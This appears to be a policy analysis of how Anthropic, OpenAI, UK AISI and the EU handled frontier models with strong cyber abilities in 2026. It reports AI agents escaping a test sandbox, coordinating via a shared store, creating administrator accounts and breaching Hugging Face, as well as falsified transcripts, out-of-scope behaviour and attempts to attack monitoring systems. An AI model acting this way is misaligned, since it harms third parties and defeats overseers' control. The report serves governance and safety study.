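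Anthropic cannot rewrite the policy secretly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a record of what changed. Critics can compare the old text with the new one, but no regulator or other outside body can block a change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fourth revision since February. Some revisions have increased oversight, such as the one in April that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

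### Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic gave its staff widespread access to an early version of Mythos Preview. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review first, which it had never done before. In testing, the model discovered and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Before Anthropic announced the model, a misconfigured publishing system exposed a blog post warning about the model's cyber abilities, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. On 7 April, 42 days after staff gained access, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected defenders.

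Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber abilities, but its *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 2.2 of the policy had no cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as a capability under "ongoing assessment", and Anthropic committed to test for it and to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". Six weeks before withholding the model, Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations in Version 3.0, which has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had not explained the removal, and suggested that the company may have come to think such risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

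Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect five days before the announcement. One change, which the company called minor, made explicit that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

Observers disagreed about what the footnote meant. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, one side read it as an admission that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might have found a specific danger that the policy was not meant to cover. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, supported the decision not to release the model publicly, arguing that a public release would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.

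The criticism is fair about the trigger. Anthropic had identified the right danger and the right remedy a year earlier, but it never wrote down what finding would require that remedy. The company could have released the model without breaking its policy, so the outcome depended on its leaders' judgement that spring. Their decision is best described as improvised, but it relied on existing staff and tools. Anthropic already had people who tested models for cyber abilities, and it could monitor misuse with probes similar to those it had developed for its weapons classifiers.

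The policy did apply to another of the model's abilities, speeding up AI research. Version 3.0 set a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of AI progress itself. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the second meaning. Five days later, it reported in the system card that its technical staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Under the first meaning, that estimate would have put the model over the threshold.

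On the second reading, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Progress also depends on computing power, so faster researchers do not speed it up in proportion. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. The company settled what its threshold meant after its staff had been using the model for five weeks, though the clarification is reasonable and Anthropic maintains that it did not significantly change the policy. The threshold also defines the "highly capable" models to which the remaining promises of delay apply.

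### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview uses staged access, which means opening a model to increasingly wide groups of users, with a decision at each step. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. The technology site Notebookcheck reported a further $4 million in donations.

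Partners may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitors them for three kinds of use: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are sometimes legitimate but could do great harm, such as developing an attack from a known flaw; and common defensive work, such as looking for flaws. It does not block any of these automatically, because defenders need to do much of what attackers do. The arrangement therefore depends on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing any misuse. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind of use and most of the second.

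The most detailed evidence of what defenders can gain comes from Anthropic's work with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, though it involved an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used the model to find several flaws in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them, and produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts.

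Anthropic then turned the task into a test for Mythos Preview, giving it five tries at each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in the old version. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that normally isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws, and nearly every successful attack relied on the same two. When Anthropic removed those two, the model succeeded with others. It exploited four distinct flaws in total, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. This is evidence for restricting Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show what Glasswing achieved, since Mozilla's users were already safe from these flaws because a less capable model had found them first.

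On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which had been missing from the first group. By then Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be disclosing, verifying and patching flaws rather than finding them, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Finding a flaw doesn't protect a hospital until somebody fixes it and the hospital installs the fix. The number of partners and the number of flaws found are therefore poor measures of containment.

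Anthropic next released the successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. The company had planned in April to widen access with added safeguards, so the general release should not count as a reversal of its earlier decision.

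Six weeks is a respectable time for a decision of this size, particularly as Anthropic also had to design the access programme. The company gave clear public reasons. It is less clear who was accountable, because the policy assigned risk decisions made under it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but its requirements did not cover this decision. Anthropic could contain the capability only temporarily, because it controlled access to its own model but could not stop other developers from building similar ones.

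### The evaluation breaches

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later restarted testing.

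At least three months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the disclosure. Part of that time may have gone on investigating the breaches and informing the victims, so detection may have taken less time. The delay is still a poor result for a company that had set up monitoring for misuse by its partners. The 24-hour review in February would not necessarily have helped, because it was meant to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems, while the evaluations put other people's systems at risk.

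Anthropic's written preparations did not fit the event well either. In version 2.2, it had promised to develop and rehearse procedures for emergencies such as a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, or a severe jailbreak of a deployed model. None of these involves a model breaking into another organisation during a test. Version 3.0, released two months before the earliest evaluations in question, left out the promise. The company may have kept rehearsing anyway, and rehearsing the listed emergencies might not have revealed a badly configured test. But a general drill for stopping all testing would have been useful whatever the cause.

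The halt limited further harm, but it came too late to protect the three organisations. Restarting the tests was consistent with halting them if Anthropic had decided beforehand what it needed to fix. In its favour, the company made the breaches and its response public. It had also been candid about weaknesses in its safety work in April, when it reported in the Mythos Preview system card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluations. These could have led it to underestimate what its models could do, and it was "not confident that we have identified all issues along these lines".

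## OpenAI: written cyber thresholds and an unplanned incident

In 2026 OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had a written rule for models with dangerous cyber abilities. It applied the rule to a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in August. A month earlier, AI agents (models that act on their own using software tools) had broken into another company's systems during an OpenAI test. The rule gave the staff on duty little help, and they improvised part of the response.

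### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. The aim is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.

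A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then apply strict security controls and add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. It must also guard against misbehaviour by the model before using it internally on a large scale.

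A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. The safeguards for a Critical model must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

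The framework outlines safeguards for a High model. For a Critical model, it defines the threshold but requires little more than halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

OpenAI staff run automated tests on a model, and reaching a preset score suggests that it may have crossed a threshold. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, which can order deeper testing and recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leaders who want to launch a product can therefore overrule the group that assesses its risks, although the framework requires a record of the group's reasoning.

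*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, judged the new version clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified, especially on the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It also criticized OpenAI for not saying how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked. The framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

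### Astra crosses the line

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber. OpenAI has sometimes applied a threshold's safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. Anthropic had handled Claude Opus 4 in much the same way.

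In early August, a few days of testing showed that Astra was much better at cyber tasks than earlier models. OpenAI concluded overnight that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent.

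Other pauses were already under way because of the July break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what stopped and when it restarted:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each workload separately before letting it resume.
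- For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. This included some training of Astra. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls.
- It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place.
- On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

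In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the incident rather than to the threshold, so it is hard to tell how much training the threshold alone would have stopped.

OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after its warning. The model had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, the model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped the protections of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

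It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required it to halt development until it had specified the safeguards for a Critical model, yet it restarted its largest run four days before the declaration and never fully stopped smaller-scale work on Astra. During August it wrote new requirements, including stronger isolation for model-written code and network controls that would still hold if one service failed. These may count as the required specification. If so, OpenAI followed the rule but wrote the decisive part of it after it already had the model. On 18 August the company still described the update to the framework as future work, and it announced no new version in *Path to Astra*.

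A complete halt might also have done harm, because some of the paused work was safety research. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. That order is sensible, but a company that had already built the secure environments would not have had to choose which work to move first.

For Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer, and OpenAI relies on further layers to catch those. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own tests, run in a simulated environment.

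The release began on 3 September with a limited group of customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

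The Astra decisions compare well with Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview on speed and published reasons, partly because of the written threshold. OpenAI had settled by April 2025 that cyber ability was the kind of danger that justified restrictions, so it did not have to argue about that. Accountability is weaker, because the framework assigns the final decision to "OpenAI Leadership" and the two August announcements appeared under the company's name, with no individual identified.

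### The alerts before the break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol; Astra was not involved. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability.

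The table follows the response, as OpenAI described it in a technical report published on 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using a shared software store as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop. |
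| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the store. | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and let evaluations resume on 7 July. |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity. | Responders investigated. |
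| 20 July | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in. | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running. |
| 25 July | The investigation was continuing. | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to realise what had happened. Its handling of the June alert was a more serious failure, because responders had identified the evaluation and the message board two weeks before the break-in began. An internal team had noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

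OpenAI therefore had the information but no working escalation route. The responders' June findings did not reach the right people in a form they understood, because in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not see how much the message board mattered. Staff treated the problem as a flaw in the software store. They were right to repair it and tell its maker, but the agents that had exploited the flaw were running again the next day. By 8 July some of them had found another way to the internet.

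OpenAI had already warned in the *Preparedness Framework* that a High model able to act alone for long periods might get past the company's sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. The framework also required safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal deployment. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, but the framework's table of thresholds does not specify whether a test counts as a deployment, and someone on call at night could hardly have settled that question.

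It is also unclear who could have overruled the advice to continue. The Safety Advisory Group judges models and safeguards, and was not designed to respond to alarms. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying others and approving a restart, which suggests that these rights were unclear in June and July.

Once OpenAI recognised the connection, it stopped the evaluations and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, all within about a day of the alert on 19 July. It told the public on 21 July. OpenAI reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but then discovered another version and shut it down on 29 July. A complete inventory of running models would have helped it find every copy, much as a list of affected systems helped with Log4j.

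The June alert looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. A large research network produces many alarms, and most presumably turn out to be harmless. Judging the on-call staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alarms they had correctly dismissed.

OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Staff of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also spent six days at OpenAI. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, so their report does not independently verify the company's account of its response. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's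 models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. Still, much of what the company disclosed is embarrassing to it, which makes the timeline more credible.

### Rules written afterwards

OpenAI's most important new rule covers likely violations of a critical security boundary. When monitoring finds one, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required staff to justify continuing. Anthropic's older policy similarly required the company to show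 that a model was safely below a threshold.

OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, so a pause should come about an hour after detection. The actual halt came 23 days after the June alert. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not answer.

These measures belong to a wider protocol that OpenAI is adding to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is and which teams must take part. The plan already had procedures for assessing severity and notifying teams, but it lacked a clear category for agents that evade controls without a human attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

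OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since METR found that the main message board appeared on 8 July and the attack began on 11 July. But monitoring examines what models write and do, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. If most alarms are false, managers will have a reason to relax the 30-minute rule.

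OpenAI improvised its July response and then turned it into standing rules. The company is probably better prepared for a similar incident than it was in June, but it learned from one that harmed Hugging Face.

### Telling those affected

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but it was slower in another case. On 18 June an agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

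Some of that time may have gone on confirming what the agent had done. But OpenAI's written procedure did not require it to move quickly. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff investigate an incident and consider whether a law requires them to report it or whether other contact is advisable. They must meet any legal deadline, but the document names only Californian and European laws. For a government elsewhere, the timing of any notification could depend on what staff judged advisable. In late August, OpenAI said it would clarify who was responsible for certain decisions, including notifying affected parties.

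### The coordination gap

Mengesha predicted some of these difficulties in March 2026. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that developers concentrate on preventing harm through tests, release conditions and limits on use, and neglect their capacity to respond together when prevention fails. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail. Developers neglect this capacity partly because a company that prepares for a shared emergency bears the expense while everyone benefits. Managers also resist precise triggers because these limit what they can decide later.

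The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between plans, and organisations might forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised.

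The Hugging Face case supports part of the argument. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only to ask about its own data. The companies then investigated the same event separately until 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials and found that an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. They might have made the connection days sooner if they had agreed on a contact and routinely exchanged such evidence. The delay mattered because agents were still taking control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

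Yet the longest delay occurred inside OpenAI, before Hugging Face had anything to report. Better coordination between companies could not have got the June alert to someone with the authority to stop the test. A registry might have helped indirectly, if having to file a plan for an agent escaping a test had forced OpenAI to decide who could stop a test. The case therefore supports the claim that developers neglect incident response more strongly than the claim that the main problem lies between organisations. The Medicare case fits Mengesha's account better. International health rules require countries to report certain signs of disease within a fixed time, even while the facts are uncertain. Under a similar duty, Australia would have been warned earlier.

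### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the press reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned public release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within scope.

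This decision depended on how the model tended to behave, which the High and Critical levels do not cover because they concern capability. The framework addresses such tendencies through the safeguards it requires, which leaves more to judgement than a capability threshold does. The timing was much better than in July because staff found the weakness in a test and OpenAI acted before any customer had the model.

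## The United Kingdom and the European Union: a standing evaluator and a new regulator

Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview, but European governments had to protect their own systems and tell hospitals, power companies and other businesses how serious the danger was. The United Kingdom had a team ready to test the model but no legal power over its release. The European Union had a detailed AI law but could not enforce its rules for such models until 2 August 2026, almost four months after Anthropic's announcement.

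### What Britain had in place

AISI, which the government set up in November 2023, is a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested the cyber abilities of successive models with increasingly difficult tasks, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

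By April 2026 AISI had built two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. It had run seven models on them, according to AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems*. It also had a partner that could turn test results into advice, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC publishes security guidance, warns organisations of possible attacks and runs the Cyber Essentials certification scheme. Shortly before the Mythos announcement, AISI and the NCSC published *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, joint advice on how defenders could use AI.

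The government also keeps a National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious threats to the country. When ministers warned businesses about Mythos, they relied on AISI's tests and cited no entry from the register. The register may have influenced planning inside government, but nothing in the public warning suggests that an entry with a written trigger prompted the response.

### From the announcement to official advice

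Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Eight days later, the technology secretary and the security minister cited AISI's results in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). On 21 April the communications regulator Ofcom passed the findings on to operators of essential services in a letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026). Financial regulators were meanwhile holding urgent talks.

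AISI had evaluated the model before its rollout, according to a press report quoted in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, so the eight days do not measure how long the testing took. AISI's access arrangements so gave the government a head start over anyone who learned of the model from the announcement.

The ministers asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting and regularly afterwards, obtain Cyber Essentials certification, follow NCSC advice and join its free early-warning service. They also told boards to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the government recommended the same measures against traditional attacks. This helps explain the speed, since nobody had to write new standards or set up a scheme. But businesses did not have to comply, so the letter could make them safer only if they acted on it.

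*UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reported on 22 April that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency". Horne did not yet consider AI a national security threat, because the models were exposing more weaknesses rather than inventing new kinds of attack.

### The 32-step attack

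AISI first gave Mythos Preview "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Each task tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many skills across several machines.

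The first cyber range, called The Last Ones, tests that combination. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Its results were still improving near that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

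Mythos Preview could not complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network that leads to the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per version, the rise from 3 to 6 on the 32-step attack could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

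The ranges were easier targets than many real networks. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ministers did not mention these limits in their letter.

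Sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, they argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger, since the lack of a catastrophe may also reflect OpenAI's safeguards or attackers' slowness to adopt new tools.

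### Why an old test gave a quick answer

Mythos Preview's result of 22 steps out of 32 means little without earlier results to compare it with. AISI already had results for earlier models on the same range, so it could interpret the new score as soon as it had run the model. *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, makes this point, noting that AISI had run the same cyber tests since 2023 and could compare models like for like.

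Building a test after the announcement would have taken far longer. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A team that started a similar project on 7 April would have finished in early September, and would then have had to test older models for comparison.

Tests also go out of date. In April AISI warned that cyber ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. Its Zero Energy range has much stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models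 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This range also had limits. It ran automated protection software but had no human or AI team responding to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in defences, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, a test that took five months to build could no longer distinguish between the two strongest models after its first use. An evaluator therefore needs to start building the next test while the current one is still useful, which requires a steady budget.

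The NCSC responded in December by telling organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, to know who owns each connected system, and to take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, argued that only the urgency of this advice was new (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

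### A law waiting for its powers

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models already applied when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those models, could not yet enforce the rules. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

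In April, the EU had pre-positioned rules without the authority to enforce them. It was also short of specialists. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. Many governments are in a similar position. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh and based on public information, found most of them better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical evaluation.

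The Commission had no power to require access, so it had to ask. By May it had been trying for weeks without success, according to its spokesperson Thomas Regnier (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Thirty members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. In late May Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which would have made it the first EU body with access (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

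The offer led to a second round of negotiation. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides had to agree on a secure way for ENISA to use the model, and heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* added that they also had to agree on how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had still not produced "effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

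On 10 September, 156 days after the original announcement, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the successor model, Mythos 5. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released to approved partners nine days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

It is unclear how much the new powers helped. In May Regnier promised that the Commission would secure access, if needed, once the powers took effect, and access came within six weeks after they did. But Washington had also eased its restrictions, and the Commission has not said whether pressure led to the agreement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. OpenAI had been offering the EU access to its cyber models since May, so the length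 of the wait seems to have depended heavily on the developer's willingness to give access.

The Commission first used its powers for a broader purpose. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It asked about their cybersecurity and safety measures, how they trained their models and whether they complied with copyright rules.

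The Commission did not name the recipients and would not disclose whether they included OpenAI and Anthropic (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests left out some providers because the Commission had recently held close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). So the two companies whose models had caused most of the alarm may have received no binding request. That would fit the AI Office's stated preference for "technical compliance dialogues" before using formal powers (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

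### Testing without a veto

If Anthropic had decided to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, AISI could have measured the danger but not prevented the sale. This made little practical difference in April, because Anthropic had already restricted the model, and hospitals and businesses deciding how urgently to repair their systems needed to know what it could do. A veto would also have had limited reach, since criminals abroad could use a model against European networks even if regulators had removed it from the European market.

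The lack of legal power mattered more in September, when AISI could not get the model it wanted to test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI pre-release access, the first time it had excluded the institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. By 11 October the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). AISI's December results came from OpenAI models, so at least that company was sharing models with the institute again.

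A legal right to test the models might have strengthened Britain's position, but it would not necessarily have secured access when the US government wanted to keep them at home. The EU had a law and still waited while US restrictions were in force. AISI is not asking for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to mandate requirements and offers to help the industry develop technical standards.

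### Speed, containment and accountability

Britain reached an authorised decision much faster than the EU. Its ministers issued their warning 8 days after the announcement, while the Commission took 141 days to make its first requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, because advising businesses is easier than investigating developers, and the Commission acted within 24 days of gaining its powers. Most of its delay came from the start date for those powers, which legislators had chosen before anyone knew about Mythos. Neither Britain nor the EU had to reverse its decision.

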